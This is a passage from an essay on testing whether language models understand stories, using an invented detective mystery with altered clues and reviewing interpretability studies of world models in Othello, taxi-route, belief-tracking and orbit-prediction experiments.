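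The argument about exams doesn't depend on the exact rates. If a person names the culprit and explains the crime, we can reasonably assume they know who was in the house, but we need to test separately whether a model does. Hills describes understanding as a range of abilities, which also supports testing them separately, but no list of questions can cover everything a reader might have got wrong.

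### Why changing a clue is a better test

When a model correctly answers a question about a story, the answer could have come from anything in the story or from the training data. A tester can narrow this down by changing one fact and leaving the rest of the story alone. If the answer changes, it must have depended on that fact. Because it can show this dependence, this is the strongest test that uses only a model's answers.

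The following invented mystery has three suspects, Julian, Miss Crane and Dobbs.

> Snow had cut off the house at noon, and only five people were in it. At dinner Julian, who was deep in debt, shouted that he hoped his uncle, old Mr Pell, would be dead by morning. Miss Crane, Pell's devoted nurse for twenty years, cut up the old man's food. Dobbs, the secretary, said nothing. Pell went up to his study at half past seven. The vicar sat in the drawing room from eight until eleven. Julian and Miss Crane sat with him for the first hour, Julian and Dobbs for the second, and Miss Crane and Dobbs for the third. Dobbs came in at nine with damp cuffs. At midnight they found Pell at his desk, stabbed, with the telephone receiver in his hand. His sister told the police that he had been talking to her when he cried out and the line went dead. The exchange had logged the end of the call at 8.20.

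Changing a single digit in the time the call ended can change the solution. The call ended at 8.20, when Julian and Miss Crane were with the vicar, so Dobbs is guilty. If it had ended at 9.20, Julian and Dobbs would have the alibi and Miss Crane would be guilty. If it had ended at 10.20, Julian would be guilty.

One version could change only the style, retelling the story in the slang of a 1930s American crime novel. The last version leaves out the time of the call and the damp cuffs, so that a reader can't tell from the text who did it.

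Suppose the original version is a published story and four readers try all five versions. The first remembers the published solution. The second knows that the murderer in detective fiction is often the person nobody would suspect, here the devoted nurse. The third accuses whoever looks most suspicious in the text, and the fourth understands the story.

| Version | Remembers the book | Goes by genre | Follows the most prominent suspicion | Comprehends |
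|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, call ends at 8.20 | Dobbs | Miss Crane | Julian | Dobbs |
| Altered clue, call ends at 9.20 | Dobbs | Miss Crane | Julian | Miss Crane |
| Altered clue, call ends at 10.20 | Dobbs | Miss Crane | Julian | Julian |
| Altered style | Dobbs | Miss Crane | Julian | Dobbs |
| Clues removed | Dobbs | Miss Crane | Julian | Can't tell |

The first three readers never change their answers. Each is right about at least one version, so a tester who used only that version could think the reader understood it. A tester who used only the original couldn't distinguish comprehension from memory. Someone guessing at random would get all four solvable versions right once in 81 attempts on average.

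The version without clues is especially good at revealing memory. A reader who still confidently names Dobbs must have learnt the answer elsewhere. A reader who understands the text might consider Julian somewhat more likely than the others because he has a motive, but shouldn't be sure.

Real models may combine these habits, so it helps to measure probabilities as well as answers. Let q be the probability that the model gives to a suspect. The effect of changing the call from 8.20 to 9.20 is

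D = log₂ (q(Crane, 9.20) / q(Dobbs, 9.20)) − log₂ (q(Crane, 8.20) / q(Dobbs, 8.20))

Suppose a model gives Dobbs a probability of 0.9 and Miss Crane 0.05 in the original, and the reverse in the altered version. Then D is about 8.3 bits, while for each of the first three readers it is zero. A habit of suspecting nurses cancels out if it multiplies Miss Crane's odds by the same amount in both versions. So a model might name Miss Crane too readily and still have a large D, which would show that it also used the clue. When only the style changes, the same calculation should give nearly zero.

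### Making the changes in a real book

In a full-length novel, one changed fact may affect dozens of passages. If the call ends an hour later, nobody can mention it at nine, and the detective's reasoning has to change throughout. Flawed Fictions shows how hard it is to make consistent changes. Ahuja and colleagues note that changing a character's nationality may mean changing the character's name too, and people rejected about 30% of the stories they checked. People should check the altered novel too, because a contradiction left in by mistake could confuse a reader who understands the story well.

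Changing the names in a famous novel isn't enough to stop a model from relying on its memory of the book. Karpinska and colleagues examined a test that changes the names and found that GPT-4 Turbo could recognise the novel from excerpts and identify the replaced names. Changing a clue works better because remembering the book then leads to the wrong answer.

People should take the test as well, to show that the altered clue is fair. Each person can read only one version, since someone who had read two would notice the changed time. A model can read every version, as long as the tester keeps earlier ones out of its context.

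### Asking for the evidence and for a second reading

The tester can also ask which sentences decide the case. For the original version, a good answer includes the time of the call and the sentence about who sat with the vicar. A reader who follows the most prominent suspicion would choose Julian's outburst. As with the WORTH test, a model may rely on sentences that aren't on the author's list of clues. The tester can avoid depending on that list by deleting the sentences the model chose. If they were its evidence, the model should become less certain. Deleting the line about Miss Crane cutting up Pell's food should make little difference.

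After revealing the murderer, the tester can ask what an earlier detail meant. In the original, Dobbs probably had damp cuffs at nine because he had just washed off the blood. In the version where the call ends at 9.20, Pell was still alive when Dobbs came in, so the cuffs have some innocent explanation. The sentence about the cuffs is the same in both versions, but what it means depends on a later fact. A reader who only knows that damp cuffs are suspicious will explain them the same way both times.

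This request is useful even when the model named the wrong person. Someone who suspected Julian may still understand everything once they learn the answer, as many readers of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* do. A model that can't reinterpret the cuffs even when given the solution probably has a more serious problem than being misled by a false clue.

### What could still explain a perfect score

A model could pass every version of this mystery just by matching times to alibis, which is a narrow part of comprehension. The tester would also need stories in which the decisive clue is a lie, a motive or something only one character knew. If the model does well on all of them, it is less likely to be using a separate trick for each kind of clue.

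The alteration could also give the answer away. In a long book, a rewritten sentence may stand out because its style differs slightly from the rest, and a model could give it extra weight. To check for this, the tester can rewrite an unimportant fact in the same way, for example by changing the time Pell went upstairs to a quarter past seven. The model's answer should stay the same.

Familiar puzzles are harder to exclude. Comparing alibis with the time of death is one of the oldest methods in detective fiction, and a model has probably read thousands of examples. It still has to find out who was where in this story, so it can't succeed without reading the text. But its success wouldn't show that it could solve a mystery that required a new kind of reasoning.

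No set of altered clues can rule out that a model is a lookup table like Block's, though a real model is far too small to be one. Altering the clues also doesn't answer Searle's objection, because he doesn't accept correct answers as evidence of understanding.

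## What models represent while they read

If a model keeps track of the chipped cup in Mara's story, researchers should be able to find that record inside the model and show that it affects the model's predictions.

### Reading an internal state and changing it

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called the internal state, which the model can use in later layers and at later tokens. These numbers have no labels, so researchers test whether they contain a particular fact by training a probe, a small separate program that takes the numbers as input and predicts the fact. For example, they could write thousands of variations on Mara's story, record the state after the brother touches the tray, and train a probe on the states from most of the stories to predict who has the chipped cup. If the probe is usually right about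 the remaining stories, the states contained enough information to work out the answer.

A probe may work out a fact that the model itself has not. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested probes on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move changes the colour of any opposing discs it traps in a line. The researchers trained simple probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white, given only the internal state of a network that had read the moves. On an untrained network, whose adjustable numbers were still random, such a probe was wrong about 26.7% of the squares, while always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47%. Yet this network had learned nothing about Othello, and 93% of its top predictions were illegal moves. The probe did better than chance because even a random network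 passes on some information about the moves it receives. A probe could similarly work out where Mara's cup is from traces of the words "turned the tray", even if the model had not.

A causal intervention shows whether the model uses the information. Researchers leave the text alone, change the model's internal state to represent a different fact, and let the model continue. If they change the state to represent the brother as having the chipped cup, the model should become more likely to predict his death.

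### A board that nobody showed the model

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small model, on lists of moves from Othello games. One version learnt from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. On games it had never seen, this copy predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

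A more flexible probe, itself a small network, misclassified 1.7% of the squares when applied to the best layer of the trained model and 26.2% when applied to the same layer of the untrained one. Training therefore made the board much easier to decode from the model's internal state.

For the intervention, they picked a square and adjusted the state until the probe reported a different disc there. Each adjustment followed the rule

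x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the internal state, L is the probe's loss with the altered board as the right answer, and α sets the size of the step. The derivative measures how L changes with a small change in each number in x, so every step makes the probe more confident of the altered board. The researchers had to do this in five successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from information the edits hadn't changed.

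Without any intervention, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when judged by the legal moves on the altered board. With the intervention, the average fell to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model couldn't have learnt the legal moves for these boards from games in which they occurred, so it must have been working them out from its record of the discs.

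Simple probes had done badly even on the trained model, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they do well when trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. A probe can therefore fail because it was trained to detect a fact in the wrong terms. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learnt the layout of the board.

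### Who filled which cup

The earliest evidence about how models represent stories concerned objects. In a 2021 study cited by Li and colleagues, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas further trained two language models on artificial tasks written in ordinary language. The models' internal states contained at least weak information about the situation that the text described.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how a model keeps track of objects, people and beliefs together. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer coffee when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, but should say that Bob's belief about the cup is unknown, because nothing suggests that he saw her fill it.

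They studied three models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and proposed that each works as follows:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it keeps the labels "second character", "second container" and "second drink" together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks back for the place where their two labels occur together and retrieves the label "second drink".
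4. It uses that label to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

To test the last step, the researchers gave the model a second story in which the characters and containers appeared in the opposite order and the drinks were new. The right answer was now the first drink, tea. They recorded the model's internal state just before it answered, then copied that state into the same point as it processed the original story, one layer at a time.

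If the copied state contained the answer itself, the model should output "tea", and it did in all 80 test cases when the researchers copied a state from after layer 56. But if the state contained only the label "first drink", the model should use that label to find the first drink in the original story, which was beer. When they copied states from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". This is much better evidence than a probe could provide, because "beer" is not the right answer to either question. The result is hard to explain unless the model uses something like the proposed label.

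They also swapped the labels in the model's state at the drinks themselves, in layers 33 to 38, and the model again answered "beer" instead of "coffee". In other stories, where the text says that one character can watch the other, the model creates another label connecting the observer with the person observed. It uses this label to add what the observer saw to the observer's beliefs.

Tracking who filled what and tracking who saw it are two small parts of a situation model, and a reader needs both to see that Mara didn't know about the turned tray. But the stories have only two characters and two containers, and nobody lies or refills anything. Labels for "first" and "second" would soon be inadequate in a novel where thirty people come and go. The model had also answered all 80 test cases correctly before they were chosen, so the experiment explains how the model succeeds but doesn't measure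 how often. All three models had post-training as well as pre-training, so their ability may not come entirely from next-token prediction.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that produces one token at a time can look further ahead than the next one. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the first line of a couplet is about someone grabbing a carrot and ends with "grab it". The model completes the second line as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and explain why somebody grabbed the carrot. Anthropic's summary says the researchers had expected the model to write without much forethought until it neared the end of the line.

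Researchers found that the model had already picked out possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before it wrote the line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended with "habit" when the researchers suppressed the internal feature for "rabbit", and with "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself. These early features therefore affected how the line ended.

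This shows that a system trained to predict the next token can prepare for a later one. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict the end of a book. "Rabbit" was only a few words away, and few words fit the rhyme. The model was also choosing its own ending rather than inferring one that a novelist had chosen, as a reader must.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which most processing is automatic and we can report and reason with only a small part of it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the automatic part to adjusting one's posture and the part we can report to planning a shopping trip.

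The Jacobian lens is a tool for finding concepts that a model is ready to express, even if it hasn't written them yet. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures the effect of an internal state on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. It therefore shows what a state tends to make the model say, rather than everything that someone could read from the state with an ordinary probe. The researchers who developed the lens call the set of representations it finds the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who study the brain's workspace, places the J-space in a band of middle layers.

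According to *The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026), the J-space takes part in silent reasoning over several steps, and removing it badly damaged flexible reasoning but left the model able to write fluently. If so, a model could continue a novel in convincing prose without the processing it needs to connect an alibi with a time of death. This would fit the loss calculations, in which few words of a detective novel depend on who did it. A researcher could also use the lens on an unseen mystery to check whether the gardener's name becomes available before anyone asks for it. If it did, that would show that the model represented him as a suspect, but not why. Calling the J-space a workspace doesn't settle whether the model has any experience of what is in it.

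### Good directions and an impossible map

In these experiments, researchers found a record and showed that the model used it. But a network can also predict well when its record of the world seems badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The models never saw a map. One learnt from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and a third from random wandering.

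For new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were possible to drive, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were as short as possible. Nearly all of the models' top predictions for the next turn were legal, and probes could usually identify which intersection the taxi had reached.

Legal turns are weak evidence of a good map, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, simply because columns are seldom full. They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead:

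- The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Whatever directions are possible after one route are possible after the other, so a model with a good map should accept the same continuations. It accepts a continuation if it gives each turn in it a probability above 1%.
- The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations. Some series of turns must then be possible after one route but not after the other, and the model should tell them apart.

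The same tests would make sense for stories. Describing the switched cups in different words should leave the possible endings the same, but changing the story so that the brother leaves the tray alone should change them.

| Routes in training data | Intersection correctly read by a probe | Compression score (perfect = 1) | Share of real differences caught (perfect = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
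| Nearly shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-route model seemed to follow. They took its directions for 6,400 trips and added streets only when the real ones couldn't account for a trip. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map of Manhattan. The map they drew from those directions was much closer to the real one.

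The shortest-route model also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, only about two thirds of its routes were possible, compared with 99% before. The random-route model did far better. Othello-GPT showed the same contrast. The version trained on random games did well on both tests, but the version trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as someone forced it to make unusual moves.

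### The model had the map but lost its place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-route model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could use those internals to identify the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. They also found evidence that the model represents the streets between intersections.

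To show that the model uses this map, the researchers changed its internal state to place the taxi at another intersection, one move from its destination. On 200 test cases, the model chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection, and never when they made no change. They also found a separate "compass" that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

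The model seemed to have an impossible map because it represents thousands of intersections in overlapping ways, and the signal for one place can partly activate others. Journeys in the test typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with about nine in training. On some of these long trips, the signal for the taxi's real position grew weak, and the model produced a turn that was legal at a different intersection.

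Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after each move. The share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. So part of the poor score came from the model losing its place on a good map. The change didn't eliminate the errors, and a model that loses its place can still take wrong turns even if its map is perfect.

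The other two models look much more like Vafa and colleagues' original description. Only 12.7% of the intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the nearly-shortest-route model met the 90% standard. Beckmann and colleagues used a different method from the earlier probes and counted intersections rather than moments in a journey, so these figures don't directly contradict the ones in the table. All three models predicted legal turns almost perfectly on ordinary routes, but only one had an accurate, usable map.

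### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn why things move from data about where they move. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the simulated positions.

Astronomers had reached this stage before Isaac Newton. Johannes Kepler could predict that planets follow ellipses, but Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun:

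F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that had learnt this law should be able to predict forces well after a few examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the orbit model a little further on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

They repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the model's predicted forces. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple program given the true masses, positions and speeds produced Newton's law every time from the same amount of data.

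In a broader test, the researchers created 100 small tasks whose answers depended on those same quantities and trained a copy of the model on each. A model that relies on Newton's account should give similar answers for planets in similar situations. This one often didn't, and it often gave similar answers for planets in different situations. Othello models had a comparable weakness, keeping enough information for the next prediction but losing some of the rest. When the researchers trained them to draw the board, they often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

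*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the model represented neighbouring intervals as no more closely related than distant ones, and even after training it captured only roughly which positions were close together. This made it unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

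When Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training, a model that could see 100 earlier positions learnt to represent the shape of the ellipse. A model that could see only two learnt to represent the force almost perfectly. One can see why from the approximate rule for the next position:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A model given only two positions has to get the bend in the path from the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, while a model given 100 positions can extend the curve instead.

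The model that extended the curve made better long-range predictions, even though it represented the cause less well. Similarly, a model could predict a great deal about country-house murders by learning how their plots usually go, while representing only vaguely why anyone kills. But Liu and colleagues used only probes and made no interventions, so their evidence that the models used the ellipse or the force is weaker than the evidence from Othello-GPT.

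### Do small models stand for large ones?

A defender of large language models can reply that networks like the taxi model learnt only one task. A taxi model trained only on efficient routes gains little from learning about side streets that those routes avoid. A language model trains on atlases, physics textbooks, novels and ordinary conversation, so a single accurate representation could help it with many kinds of text. Sutskever's argument that text is a projection of the world depends on this variety.

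The comparison between routes partly supports this reply, since the more varied data produced a much better map. Size mattered less, as Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower random-route model, with 384 numbers in each internal state instead of 1,600, completed 77.5% of its journeys with detours, compared with 63.1% for the large one. In both novels and championship games, people choose each step for a purpose, so a model might see too few unusual situations to learn what follows from them, although novels are far more varied than games of Othello.

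Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models in their 2024 study, and the results count against the reply. The models had to reason about how three people could sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements each set allowed, and it scored 0.21 on the compression test. The other seven models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

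In the 2025 study, three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure. But the instructions called the numbers "outcomes" without saying that they were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. The study shows that a model can fail to recognise when a law applies, not that it has no representation of the law. All three models are more than a year old.

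### From a few sentences to a whole novel

The positive experiments make it reasonable to think that a model can build part of a situation model from a text and use it, but their inputs were short. A game of Othello lasts at most 60 moves, the taxi routes had fewer than 100 directions, and the stories about Bob and Carla are only a few sentences long. A detective novel of 130,000 tokens is over a thousand times as long as the longest taxi route, and the experiments don't show whether a model would keep what it had built until the last chapter.

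The taxi model suggests one way a model reading a novel could fail. Its map stayed accurate, but it became worse at tracking its position after many moves on an unfamiliar journey. A model could likewise represent all the characters accurately and still apply the cook's alibi to the housekeeper two hundred pages later. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, in which language models formed representations of new information in a text but sometimes failed to use them when needed. In both cases, a probe would give an encouraging result even though the model would name the wrong person.

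Researchers would also have trouble deciding what to look for, because a novel, unlike an Othello board, has no fixed list of things to track. A reader may not learn until the last chapter that the position of a chair matters.

In the mystery about old Mr Pell, the solution depends on when a telephone call ended. To test whether a model has connected that time with the alibis, a researcher could find the internal state that represents 8.20 and change it to represent 9.20 without changing the text. If the model has made the connection, it should stop accusing Dobbs and accuse Miss Crane. The location of the change matters, because copying the state from just before the name could carry over the answer itself, as it did with "tea". In a full novel, dozens of other passages might also depend on the time of the call, and the model could use them to restore the original time, much as Othello-GPT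 partly restored its board.

A probe for the culprit would have to be trained on a model's internal states from many mysteries with known solutions. The probe itself could learn from these that devoted nurses are often guilty, and then identify the right person from internal states that encoded only the cast list. Researchers could detect this by testing the probe on versions of one story whose clues point to different culprits, because a probe that relied on this pattern would pick the nurse every time.
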